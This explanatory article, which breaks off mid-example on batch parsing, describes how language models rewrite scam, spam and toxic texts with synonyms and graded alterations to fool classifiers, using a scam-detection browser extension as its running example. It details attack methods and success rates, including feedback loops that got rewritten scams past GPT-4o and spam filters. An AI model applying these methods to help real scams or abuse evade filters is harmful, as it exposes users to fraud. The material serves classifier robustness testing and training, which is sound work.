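# Using language models to write synonym-based and graded adversarial rewrites of text for training and testing classifiers

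## What is an adversarial rewrite, and why have a language model write it?

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as scam or legitimate, toxic or harmless, and favourable or unfavourable review. An adversarial rewrite is an altered version of a text that a classifier labels wrongly, even though the correct label has not changed. Researchers use these rewrites to test the filters for inboxes, comment sections and browsers, and developers train filters on them to try to make the filters harder to fool. For years, people did the rewriting, or programs did it by swapping one word at a time. Developers now also prompt large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to reword texts in bulk.

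*Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities* (2024), a study of scam detection, includes a loan scam message that opens "We are an investment and loan financing group." An edited version places the firm in New York City, widens the range of interest rates, drops the riskiest terms, adopts a formal tone and gives more generic contact details. The edited message is still a scam, but a language model used as a scam filter classified it as legitimate.

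Three roles recur in this work. The target classifier is the model being trained or tested. The rewriting model is the language model prompted to alter the texts. Some set-ups add a judge model, a language model that compares the original with the rewrite and checks whether the meaning or the class stayed the same. One commercial model can fill all three roles. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite spam and abuse, score the rewrites for similarity, and classify the results.

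### What has to stay the same

Write x for the original text, x′ for the rewrite and f for the target classifier. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) adds an imaginary oracle, c, which returns the correct label for any text whatever. The rewrite is adversarial when

f(x) = c(x),  c(x′) = c(x),  and f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

An adversarial rewrite x′ has the same correct label as the original text x, but the classifier labels x correctly and x′ incorrectly. Definitions usually also limit how much x′ may differ from x.

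A data set supplies c(x) because people labelled the originals, and running the classifier gives f(x) and f(x′), but no oracle is available to give c(x′), the correct label of the rewrite. Attack programs therefore use a similarity score instead. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced an attack, TextFooler, whose formal conditions are f(x′) ≠ f(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε, where ε is the lowest similarity they accept. They also want human readers to give x′ the original label, but the formal conditions don't include this requirement. Suppose a rewrite changes "the food was good" to "the food was bad" and the similarity stays above ε. The classifier correctly switches from positive to negative, but the rewrite counts as a successful attack because it meets both conditions.

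A rewrite is valid if careful readers would still give it the original label. Meaning drift is any change in what the text says, whether or not the correct label changes too. The rewrite of the loan scam added an address, so its meaning drifted a little, but it was still valid.

Programs commonly measure closeness in two ways. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, counts the character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Embedding similarity is the cosine between the vectors that a sentence encoder (a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers) assigns to the two texts; a value of 1 means the vectors point the same way. Edit distance is a poor guide to meaning, since changing "good" to "bad" takes three edits while changing "perfect" to "spotless" takes six. Embedding similarity tracks meaning better, but it is still a proxy for the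 oracle.

A good adversarial rewrite keeps the original text's meaning and label, and is difficult for the classifier. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100%. These three properties are easy to confuse, but a rewrite can have any one of them without the others.

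A rewrite can keep the meaning, keep the correct label, or fool the classifier without doing the other two. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label, so a classifier that switches its answer has made no mistake. Replacing a loan scam with a lottery scam that the filter already catches keeps the correct label, but it changes the meaning and doesn't fool the filter. Sultana and colleagues gave a toxicity classifier a sentence saying that it is not appropriate to address someone with a certain insult, and the classifier returned a toxicity score of 0.966. Rewriting a real insult as that reprimand would change both the meaning and the correct label, yet the classifier would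 still get it wrong.

An alteration can look like a spammer's trick without being adversarial. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a filter for text-message spam to 98.75% accuracy, then tested it on spam with spellings such as "netw0rk cust0mer", stray spaces and a polite closing phrase. Most of the spam scores changed only slightly, and no message's classification changed from spam to legitimate.

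### Three uses and two scores

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, made without regard to the classifier's errors, so that the training data covers more ways of wording the same thing. Adversarial training trains the classifier on examples chosen or designed to make it fail. In stress-testing, the tester runs a finished classifier on rewrites and counts the errors, without training it further.

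TextAttack, the Python toolkit that Morris and colleagues built, separates data augmentation from adversarial training. Its augmentation command applies word-swapping rules to the training set without using a target classifier. Its adversarial training attacks the classifier, trains it on the results, and periodically makes new attacks suited to its current weaknesses. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) trains a detector of hidden malicious instructions on simulated language-model paraphrases, so that attackers cannot get past it simply by rewording.

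Whether a rewrite counts as augmentation or attack depends on how people select the examples, and even a paraphrase written with no intent to deceive can work as an attack. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, worked with a classifier that separates true personal stories from invented ones. When they asked Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model, to paraphrase the stories, with no mention of deception, the classifier labelled 35.4% of the invented ones as true. When the prompt asked the model to make them look true, the figure was 53.8% at the first attempt. Some of both figures may be regression to the mean, since the classifier had labelled all the original stories correctly with at least 80% confidence, but that less easily explains the difference between the two prompts.

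An invalid rewrite that keeps its old label causes label noise, meaning examples with wrong labels. Classifiers trained on these examples learn mistakes, and classifiers tested on them are marked wrong for correct answers.

Attack success rate, one of two scores that recur in the literature, is the share of correctly classified texts whose rewrites the classifier gets wrong. If a filter catches 90 of 100 scam messages, the tester rewrites only those 90, because the filter already missed the other ten. If the filter then misses 27 of the rewrites, the attack success rate is 27/90, or 30%.

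The success rate of adversarial rewrites depends on which attempts are counted. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, Josten and Weis (2024) had GPT-3.5 reword spam and ran the results through SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter. On emails stripped to minimal headers, the filter missed 101 of 137 rewrites, or 73.7%. The paper also reports a rate of 95.8%, but that figure includes 1,902 emails, out of 2,091, that the filter had already missed before rewording. GPT-3.5 also refused 44 of the 181 rewriting requests, and counting each refusal as a failed attack lowers the 73.7% to about 56%. Only the 73.7% fits the definition above, but the 56% may be more useful for estimating how often a spammer starting from scratch would succeed.

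Most classifiers return a score, and the system raises an alarm when that score is above a chosen threshold. Detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of harmful items that score above the threshold when it is set so that 1% of harmless items do. With 500 harmless pages and 500 scam pages, for example, the threshold is set so that five harmless pages score above it. If 490 scam pages also score above it, the detection rate is 98%. Fixing the false positive rate in advance prevents a classifier from getting a high detection rate by flagging everything, which matters for a browser tool because nearly all the pages people visit are harmless. However, with 500 harmless pages, the threshold depends on the scores of only a handful of them. Unlike attack success rate, this measure also counts harmful items that the classifier would have missed in their original wording.

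### Where the substitute words came from

The idea of rewording spam to get past filters is older than software that could do it. In *So Far, So Good*, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) surveyed the tricks that spammers were trying against Bayesian filters, which score a message by how often its words have occurred in earlier spam. Misspelling backfired, as Graham's own filter gave "V1agra" a higher spam probability (.9998) than "Viagra" (.9848). Graham expected spammers to succeed in hiding spammy words only by rewriting the message in less spammy language. This took real work, since a mortgage spammer, for example, would have to do without "refinance", "lenders" and "mortgage". Graham observed that spamming software could insert random words, but that it "would take AI" to rewrite a message.

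Researchers first automated the smallest part of the job, synonym replacement, in which a program swaps individual words for near-equivalents and leaves the sentence structure alone. Some attacks drew the replacement words from dictionaries such as WordNet, a database of English words and their synonyms. Others used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways.

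TextFooler belongs to the word-vector family. It first ranks the words in a text by influence, deleting each in turn and recording how far the classifier's confidence in the right label falls. Starting with the most influential word, it collects up to 50 neighbours whose vectors have a cosine above 0.7 with the original's. It discards candidates that have a different part of speech or make the whole sentence too dissimilar from the original, then tries the rest on the classifier. If any change the classifier's answer, it keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers confidence most and moves to the next word. On short film reviews, Jin and colleagues cut the accuracy of BERT, a pre-trained language model they had tuned as a classifier, from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack changed about one word in six and queried the classifier about 166 times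 per review.

TextFooler's replacements were often odd because word vectors do not depend on the sentence. The "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", for example, can be replaced with "broke". *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), which gives that example, instead uses BERT, a masked language model trained to fill gaps in sentences. The attack hides a word and uses BERT to generate replacements that suit the context, so it is more likely to find "terrible". For one set of reviews, readers rated the naturalness of BAE's replacements at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for TextFooler's and 4.26 for the originals.

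But a gap-filling model picks words that fit the context, and "bad" fits "the food was ___" as well as "good" does. Garg and Ramakrishnan used a sentence encoder to screen out such reversals, but screening misses some bad swaps. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler, which also screens its swaps, had changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Swaps like this sometimes changed the correct label.

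### What a prompt can and cannot replace

A prompted language model seemed likely to fix much of this. It takes the whole message as input, so it can choose a synonym that matches the sense of "poor" in the sentence. It can also restructure a sentence, while a dictionary only allows word swaps. It accepts constraints in plain English, such as Josten and Weis's instruction to preserve all links, and it can work without the classifier's confidence scores. It is also cheap. Josten and Weis paid 0.17 cents per email.

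The language model did far better than word swaps in their comparison. They also built a dictionary of more than 750 spam-like words with milder alternatives and applied it to the same emails. The swaps got 0.4% of the emails past SpamAssassin with the original headers and none with minimal headers, while the language model's rewrites got 9.4% and 73.7% past it. The emails were almost 20 years old and the filter ran in its default configuration, so the absolute numbers are weak evidence of how a well-kept mail server would perform today, but both methods were tested against the same filter. *Constructing and Benchmarking* (2025) reports that Afane and colleagues likewise found that rephrasing by language models substantially lowered the accuracy of Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint.

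The synonym swaps here do much less damage than TextFooler's, which drastically reduced BERT's accuracy, because they are chosen without a search. Morris and colleagues divide every attack into four parts: a goal, a way of generating changes, constraints on those changes, and a search that keeps trying changes against the classifier. TextFooler tests its synonyms on the target classifier and keeps the ones that do damage, while simply swapping in synonyms from a dictionary skips this testing. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) also found that synonym replacement did not significantly reduce performance under some methods of choosing which words to change.

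A language model that gets one prompt and returns one answer generates changes and may respect the constraints, but it does not search for a rewrite that fools the classifier. Sultana and colleagues tested an earlier attack, PromptAttack, against GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B as classifiers. In PromptAttack, a language model follows fixed instructions such as adding typos or replacing words with synonyms. It succeeded at most 1.15% of the time on any of their five data sets. Their own best method reports the classifier's decision back to the language models for up to eight rounds, and it fooled GPT-4o in 47% to 97% of cases, depending on the data set. Some of those rewrites were no longer offensive or no longer contained the scam link, so the true rates are probably lower.

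Even with feedback, a language model may be good at changing a classifier's decision in only one direction. Pfründer and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 and human volunteers up to ten attempts each. Llama made 90.6% of the invented stories pass as true, compared with 52.7% for the volunteers. It made 4.2% of the true stories look invented, compared with 52.2% for the volunteers. The experiment covers only one target classifier and one style of prompt, but a developer who wants hard examples from both classes should still check that the rewriting model can produce both.

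### The running example: PP3D

*PP3D* (King, Ozen and colleagues, 2025) describes Pixel Patrol 3D, a browser extension that warns people about scam pages. It looks for pages that push visitors into an unsafe action, rather than phishing pages that collect passwords. Its training data cover six kinds: fake software downloads, scareware, technical-support scams, pages that trick visitors into allowing notifications, fake lotteries, and sign-up scams for bogus services.

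The extension takes a screenshot of the page, and a text-recognition program, Tesseract, reads the words off the image. This is slower than reading the page's HTML, but it works even when scammers store their text as pictures or use fonts that display meaningless characters as legible words. A small image network, MobileNetV3-Small, turns the screenshot into 576 numbers, and a small language network, BERT-mini, turns the recognised text into 128 more. A final network uses all 704 to label the page benign or malicious. The model takes up about 30 megabytes and runs on the user's device.

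The detector caught more than 99% of 500 scam pages and wrongly flagged 1% of 500 harmless ones, none of which were in its training data. It also caught 97.8% of 137 screenshots that the team collected months later from ten new scam campaigns.

King and colleagues used language models to rewrite only the recognised text, so the rewrites affect only the language half of the detector. For data augmentation, they had Llama 3.3 70B replace words with synonyms. For stress-testing and adversarial training, they had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini follow a graded scheme with five numbered levels, each requiring a stronger alteration of the same text than the one before.

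## How is a language model asked to replace words with synonyms?

Developers use two main methods for synonym replacement. They can give the rewriting model a whole text and let it choose both the words to change and their replacements. Alternatively, they can use a search program that picks one word at a time, prompts the model only for possible replacements, and tests each one on the target classifier. The first method takes far fewer calls and suits data augmentation, but the second is much better at finding wordings that the classifier gets wrong.

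### Giving the model the whole text

King and colleagues used the whole-text design to enlarge PP3D's training data. They started with 6,512 screenshots of scam pages and the text recognised on each, and tripled these to 19,536 examples by altering the images and using Llama 3.3 70B to alter the texts.

The model was asked to replace words that matter to the meaning, such as verbs, nouns and adjectives. Words like "the" and "of" have few synonyms, and a classifier would learn little from changes to them. But if every scareware page in the training data calls the computer "infected", the classifier may depend on that word, and a copy that says "compromised" gives it a second word to learn from.

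They also asked the model to keep the meaning and structure of each text. Each copy keeps the original's label, and no one reads the copies to check it, so small changes are safer. Web pages also consist largely of fragments, such as headlines, warnings and buttons, and a model allowed to restructure them might merge a warning with the button below it.

Llama also had to leave nonsensical phrases uncorrected. The text comes from Tesseract, which misreads letters and picks up stray marks. Leaving these errors in keeps the training text similar to what the finished extension will read from users' screens. The training set also held 100,000 screenshots of harmless pages, which King and colleagues did not augment, so if Llama had tidied the scam texts, the classifier could have learned that clean spelling is a sign of a scam.

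The ban on notes and commentary prevents a similar problem. Chat models often begin an answer with a phrase such as "Here is the revised text". In this training set, such a phrase would have appeared only in scam examples, so the classifier could have learned to rely on it even though it would not help detect real scams.

A subtler version of this risk, which no instruction removes, is that the synonyms Llama uses most often also appear only in the scam class. The detector did well on unaltered scam pages, so it evidently did not depend on these synonyms. Any harm would more likely be false alarms on harmless pages that a language model helped to write. Rewriting some of the harmless texts too would be a simple precaution.

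The PP3D prompt sets no limit on how many words may change, and it names no words to protect. The following prompt, written for this example, adds both:

> A program read the text below from a screenshot of a web page. Replace up to four nouns, verbs or adjectives with words that have the same meaning in this text. Do not change names, numbers, button labels or words such as "not" and "never". Copy garbled or misspelled passages exactly. Return only the altered text.

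Suppose the program read this from a fake warning:

> WARNlNG! Your computer is infected. xq7 |l Do not shut down. Call our certified technicians to remove the harmful files: 555-0142.

A good answer would be:

> WARNlNG! Your machine is infected. xq7 |l Do not shut down. Call our qualified technicians to delete the dangerous files: 555-0142.

The rewrite is still plainly a technical-support scam. It changes four words and keeps the misread "WARNlNG", the stray characters, the negation and the phone number.

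The model may not follow every limit in the prompt, but a developer can check several of these requirements with ordinary code, for example by counting the changed words and comparing the digits. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, built such a check into PromptAttack, the prompt-only attack that did poorly in Sultana and colleagues' tests. One of its instructions is to replace at most two words in the sentence with synonyms. A program then measures the share of words that changed and the similarity of the two texts, and returns the original if either measurement is outside its limit.

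### Letting a search program choose the word

*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLM-Attack, an early attack of the second kind. Like TextFooler, it ranks the words and then replaces them one by one, but it gets the synonyms from a language model, ChatGLM-Pro, instead of from word vectors.

The program first gives each word w in the text x an importance score:

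I(w) = P(y | x) − P(y | x with w masked).

Here y is the correct label and P is the probability that the classifier assigns to it. To mask a word, the program replaces it with a marker that stands for an unknown word. Suppose a classifier gives "Your computer is infected, call support today" a 0.96 probability of being a scam. Masking some of the words might give these (invented) results:

| Masked word | Probability of scam | Importance |
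|---|---|---|
| infected | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| support | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| call | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| computer | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| today | 0.97 | −0.01 |

The program would attack "infected" first. The negative score for "today" means that the classifier was slightly more confident without it.

These scores depend on the classifier as much as on the text. *TF-Attack* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scored the same sentence with two models. BERT's scores were concentrated on a few words, while those of LLaMA, a much larger model, were almost even. Masking one word at a time can also miss important words. If "infected" and "virus" are each enough to produce the classifier's label, masking either one changes little, so both get low scores.

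The program then prompts the language model for 15 synonyms of the chosen word as it is used in the sentence, ranked from closest to most distant. Wang and colleagues asked for replacements that keep the sentence's meaning and grammar, given as a numbered list with nothing else. They chose 15 after testing different list lengths on 50 film reviews.

Before trying the candidates on the classifier, the program discards any that have a different part of speech from the original word, have a word vector too far from the original's, or make the sentence too different, as measured by a sentence encoder. It never changes pronouns, common function words, or the names of people, places and companies, and it changes at most 40% of the words in a text.

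Wang and colleagues included the sentence encoder to catch malformed answers, such as an explanation instead of a single word, and did not expect it to catch bad synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022) had already shown in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that bad swaps hardly change an encoder's similarity score. In their tests, replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

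Wang and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers on 500 reviews from each of three data sets. They ran TextFooler and BAE twice each, once with the attack's own checks and once with LLM-Attack's. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | Short film reviews | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, own checks | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, LLM-Attack's checks | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
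| BAE, own checks | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| BAE, LLM-Attack's checks | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

An attack succeeds if any one candidate changes the classifier's label, so stricter checks lower the success rate by leaving fewer candidates to try. Many of the lost successes were not real because the rewrite had changed the meaning, as when BAE changed "some fine acting" to "some bad acting". But strict checks also discard good synonyms, so the lower rates cannot be taken as the true ones.

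Wang and colleagues point out that more of TextFooler's candidates pass a distance check because TextFooler already uses distance between word vectors to choose them. A language model doesn't choose its candidates this way, so the check may reject good ones. For example, "compromised" is a good substitute for "infected" when the subject is a computer, but the two words' vectors may be far apart because people use them differently elsewhere. The comparison may therefore understate what the language model could do.

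Even so, LLM-Attack lost to TextFooler on all three data sets under the same checks, though it beat BAE on all three. Wang and colleagues argue for it mainly on quality, because human raters preferred its output. A current model would probably suggest better synonyms than ChatGLM-Pro did in 2023, but better synonyms don't necessarily fool the classifier.

Length matters too, because the 40% limit allows about eight changes in the short reviews, which average 22 words, and 112 in the IMDB reviews, which average 280. Wang and colleagues also suggest that classifiers rely more on surface clues in long documents.

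### Finding the words that flip labels

LLM-Attack ranks the words already in the text. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) instead ranked possible replacement words. They had noticed that many successful attacks changed only one word, including 49.2% of TextFooler's successes on short film reviews, and that the same words recurred. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology news.

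For each word w in the classifier's vocabulary, they defined κ(w) as the share of correctly classified texts that w can flip. A word flips a text if putting it in place of some other word, at any position, makes the classifier change its answer. The robustness measure ρ is the share of all pairs of a word and a text in which no position works. It follows that

ρ = 1 − (the average of κ(w) over the vocabulary).

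For example, four texts and a vocabulary of five words make 20 pairs. If one word flips two of the texts, another flips one and the rest flip none, then 17 of the 20 pairs are safe and ρ is 0.85. Attack success rate depends only on whether an attacker found some way to flip each text, while ρ also depends on how many words would have worked.

Xu and colleagues tried every word at every position for two BERT classifiers, which took 197 and 115 hours on a graphics processor. ρ was 90.9% for news topics and 83.8% for film reviews. The top 0.1% of words, about 30 out of 30,000, could flip the classification of up to 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews.

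MIT's own article, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025), describes this finding differently. According to the article, 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all flips in some applications, whereas the paper's figure is a share of the texts. A ρ of 83.8% means that the average word flips 16.2% of the film reviews, so even if the top 0.1% of words flipped every review, they would account for only about 0.6% of all flips.

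These counts also include flips where the new word changes the text's meaning. If putting "awful" into a glowing review changes the label, that counts as a flip, although the new label may be right. A high κ can therefore mean either that the classifier gives a word too much weight or that the word should affect the label.

The attack built on this measure, SP-Attack, avoids the exhaustive search by using the classifier's gradients to estimate how much each word would lower the probability of the correct label at each position. It tests the most promising replacements first and stops after a run of failures. This can miss some flips, so the estimate of ρ may be too high but is never too low. SP-Attack then takes the 50 words with the highest estimated κ, tries them at different positions in the text, and collects up to 50 versions that change the label. It returns the one with the best combined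 score for similarity and fluency.

SP-Attack fooled the BERT classifiers on 82.7% of news items and 93.5% of film reviews by changing one word in each. Human annotators judged that 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered reviews kept their original label. Xu and colleagues also retrained classifiers on one-word changes, a defence they call SP-Defense.

SP-Attack takes its replacement words from the classifier's vocabulary. No generative model writes or suggests any text, although the paper's subtitle begins "Using LLMs to Create Synthetic Training Examples". The language model is BERT, which serves as the target classifier and, separately, scores the fluency of each altered sentence. In the paper, a sentence encoder and human annotators compare the meanings of the original and altered sentences, whereas according to MIT's article another large language model does this. SP-Attack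 is therefore weak evidence about prompting, but it is useful to a developer, who has access to the classifier's gradients and can list the words most likely to change its predictions before prompting a language model.

### What each design costs and what it finds

The whole-text design needs at most one call to the language model per rewrite and no queries to the classifier. For a 280-word review, LLM-Attack queries the classifier 281 times to rank the words. It then makes up to 112 calls to the language model, one for each word it is allowed to change, and up to 1,680 more queries to test the candidates. For a 22-word review, it makes 23 queries to rank the words, then up to eight calls and 120 more queries.

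The importance of limiting queries to the classifier depends on who is running the attack. A developer with a small classifier on a local machine can run 2,000 queries cheaply, and the main expense is the calls to the language model. An outsider attacking a social media filter has to use fewer queries, because the platform may block an account that posts too often. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, cite estimates that platforms allow 10 to 100 posts a day, and they generally limited their attacks to 50 queries.

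Recent work keeps the search but tries to make it more efficient. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still measures importance by removing each word in turn, but *LBA* (2026) works within a fixed query budget and uses only the classifier's predicted label. *SEP-Attack* (2026) prepares its synonym swaps on a group of stand-in classifiers before trying them on the target. TF-Attack has ChatGPT sort all the words into five levels of importance in a single call. This saves one query per word, but ChatGPT ranks the words by how much they matter to the meaning, not by how sensitive the classifier is to them.

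The extra queries make finding errors much more likely. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) comes close to a direct comparison, using two small language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, as the classifiers. In the first method, each model followed PromptAttack's instruction to swap in synonyms, with no feedback, and then classified its own rewrites. This succeeded in 0.3% to 3.6% of cases. In the second, a program picked up to five words at random, tried synonyms from a set of word vectors, and kept the swaps that lowered the classifier's stated confidence. This succeeded in 18% to 46% of cases. When Llama classified film reviews, the two methods averaged about 21 and 22 queries per text, so the number of attempts does not explain the gap there.

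Feedback is probably not the whole explanation either, because the two methods used different synonyms, and some of the guided method's synonyms were poor. In one successful attack, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women". A language model asked for synonyms would be unlikely to suggest "heed", so part of the guided method's advantage may come from words that a better source would have left out.

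A drawback of search is that its results are specific to one classifier. Li and colleagues tested film reviews that an earlier attack, BERT-Attack, had altered to fool a BERT classifier. The altered reviews fooled that classifier 91.0% of the time, but fooled five other models only 8.7% to 19.8% of the time. A developer who retrains or replaces the classifier would therefore need to run the search again. Whole-text rewrites do not depend on any classifier, so a developer can reuse them, though few may be difficult for any particular model.

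The designs also differ in how varied their rewrites are. Whole-text rewrites can vary phrases as well as words, while a word-by-word search usually stays close to the original, and SP-Attack has only 50 words to choose from. King and colleagues told Llama that each output should be unique, but such an instruction doesn't guarantee variety. A model can follow it within one answer, but has no access to what it wrote in other calls.

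TREPAT, an attack by Przybyła and colleagues, combines the two designs. It splits a text into fragments and has a language model rephrase each one. In early tests, the rephrasings were rarely useful as attacks because they changed too much at once, so a program compares each one with the original and separates out the individual changes. One model turned "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". The program extracts three changes: "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease". TREPAT then tests these changes alone and in combination, always keeping the five versions that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the original label. Przybyła and colleagues report that this worked better than word-by-word attacks when queries were limited, especially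 on long news articles. TREPAT is probably the most promising of these designs for a developer who wants fluent text that also exposes errors.

### Where synonym swaps go wrong

The most common failure in older attacks was using a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to speak well of something, but a dictionary also lists "urge" as a synonym for a different sense. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps by an attack that uses WordNet synonyms. By their count, 75.4% used a synonym for the wrong sense and 20.2% used one for the right sense. Raising the similarity threshold for word vectors did not solve the problem, because the vectors of inflected forms, such as "recommends", are often closer to the original than those of true synonyms.

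A prompted language model should make this mistake less often, but even a synonym of the right sense may not suit the sentence. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) separates the two tasks and warns that methods for choosing substitutes can rely too heavily on pure synonyms. For instance, LLM-Attack's showcase example changes "you'll be rewarded with some fine acting" to "you'll be advantaged with some fine acting". The evaluators preferred this version to the alternatives, but few people would write it.

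Technical terms often have no synonyms. "Your driver is out of date" cannot become "Your motorist is out of date", and "hard drive" cannot become "difficult drive". Button labels are a special case that matters for PP3D. A page that tricks people into accepting notifications may tell them to "Click Allow" because the browser's real button is labeled "Allow". "Click Permit" means the same thing, but visitors can't follow that instruction, so a real scammer would be unlikely to use it.

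In a negated statement, a small change can reverse or weaken the meaning. A bank's notice might say "We never ask for your password". If the model replaces "never" with "rarely", the harmless notice starts to look like preparation for a scam. Replacing "legitimate" with "fraudulent" in "This offer is not legitimate" turns a warning into a reassurance. Protecting "not" would not prevent this, because the model changed the word after it.

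Word replacement can wrongly change names, because names often contain ordinary words. Wang and colleagues cite a review of a film called "Stupid Teenagers Must Die", whose title BAE changed to "Stupid Teenagers I Died". Their name recogniser is meant to prevent this, but such tools may miss a brand name that a scammer has deliberately misspelled.

The hardest words to replace are the ones that define the class. Replacing "idiot" with "silly person" may make an insult too mild to count as toxic, and replacing "shares" with "portions" may remove the only sign that a news item is about business. Importance scores make this problem worse because a well-trained classifier relies most on the words that actually determine the class. Those words get the highest scores, so the search tries to replace them first.

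Protecting all such words would keep the labels correct, but the classifier would never have to recognise a scam without its usual vocabulary. A developer could instead let the model replace these words, and have a person or a judge model check only the rewrites where it does. The check would accept "Your computer is compromised" and reject "Your computer is unwell".

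## How are thousands of texts sent, returned and matched to their originals?

Developers usually reach a rewriting model through an API, an interface that lets their program send a prompt and receive the reply. When the provider limits the number of requests per minute, developers can process a data set faster by putting several texts in each request. But the reply then arrives as one block of text, which the program has to split and match piece by piece to the originals.

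### Ten texts at a time, or one

To make PP3D's synonym replacements, King and colleagues put ten texts in each request, labelled "Text 1:" to "Text 10:", and told Llama 3.3 to label its rewrites the same way. Their program sent the requests asynchronously, without waiting for one reply before sending the next. A queue kept it within a limit of 100 requests a minute at Groq, the company hosting the model. The program then split each reply using regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. A pattern for the word "Text", a number and a colon finds each label, and the words from there to the next label are one rewrite.

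At ten texts per request, the 6,512 scam texts need 652 requests, which take at least six and a half minutes to send. Sending one text per request would take at least 65 minutes. If tripling the scam examples took two rewrites of each text, both times double.

For the graded rewrites, King and colleagues sent gpt-4.1-mini one text per request and asked for five versions, labelled "Level 1:" to "Level 5:". They did this to stay within the model's token limits (a token is a word or part of a word) and to control the output precisely. Ten texts per request would have required fifty rewrites in one reply. With one text per request, a parsing mistake might mix up two levels of the same text, but it cannot match a rewrite to the wrong original.

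Asking for several paraphrases in one call seems to do little harm. In *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 paraphrase Reddit comments, asking for either one paraphrase per call or several. The average embedding similarity to the original was about 0.70 for single paraphrases and 0.68 to 0.69 for several.

### What batching saves

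Sending texts in batches saves money because each batch needs only one copy of the instructions. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) used eight models to label 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. Batches of 100 cut token costs by more than 80%, and six of the eight models stayed within two percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets.

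Batching saves much less on rewriting than on labelling, because the model has to return a whole text instead of a short label. PP3D's instructions are about 90 words long. Suppose that a page and its rewrite are each 150 words long, and that output costs five times as much as input, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Pipal and colleagues' study. A page sent on its own then costs as much as 990 words of input, and a page in a batch of ten costs as much as 909, which is only 8% less. For a data set the size of PP3D's, the main benefit of batching is finishing about an hour sooner.

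Large batches also fail more often. In tests reported in *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), the share of items for which the model returned no prediction rose from 2.9% in batches of 10 to 41.5% in batches of 50. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 82% or 83% throughout, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the missing items. The paper recommends batches of 20. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) reports that the accuracy of three Qwen3 models fell sharply as batches grew towards 64, and that some output was repetitive or malformed.

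The safe batch size depends on the model. In Pipal and colleagues' tests, two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches and returned many replies that the program could not parse, while no other model had more than 1.5% parsing failures at any size. Small batches can also make labelling more accurate. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) found that in more than half of the configurations, sending one text per call was not the most accurate choice.

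These studies all measured labels or answers, but a model asked for rewrites can return ten well-formed texts that it has barely changed. The closest evidence comes from grammar correction. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) had seven models correct 4,384 sentences, many of them by language learners, while changing as little as possible. GPT-4.1-mini left 31.7% of the sentences untouched when they were sent one at a time, 42.7% in batches of 15 and 49.2% in batches of 120. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the share rose from 43.8% to 80.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, and its share of sentences with six or more edits rose from 2.7% to 4.2%.

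Karpo and Chernodub suggest that a model gives less attention to each sentence in a long prompt, though they did not test this explanation. If the same is true of synonym prompts, a larger share of the rewrites in bigger batches will be near-copies of the originals. Batch size should therefore be the same for every class. If a developer sends scams ten at a time and harmless pages one at a time, the harmless pages may come back more heavily rewritten, and the classifier could learn to tell the classes apart by that difference.

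### When the numbering slips

Suppose that a batch alternates between scam and harmless texts. The model merges texts 4 and 5 into one rewrite, then carries on counting, so the reply has nine items labelled "Text 1:" to "Text 9:". The program attaches them as follows:

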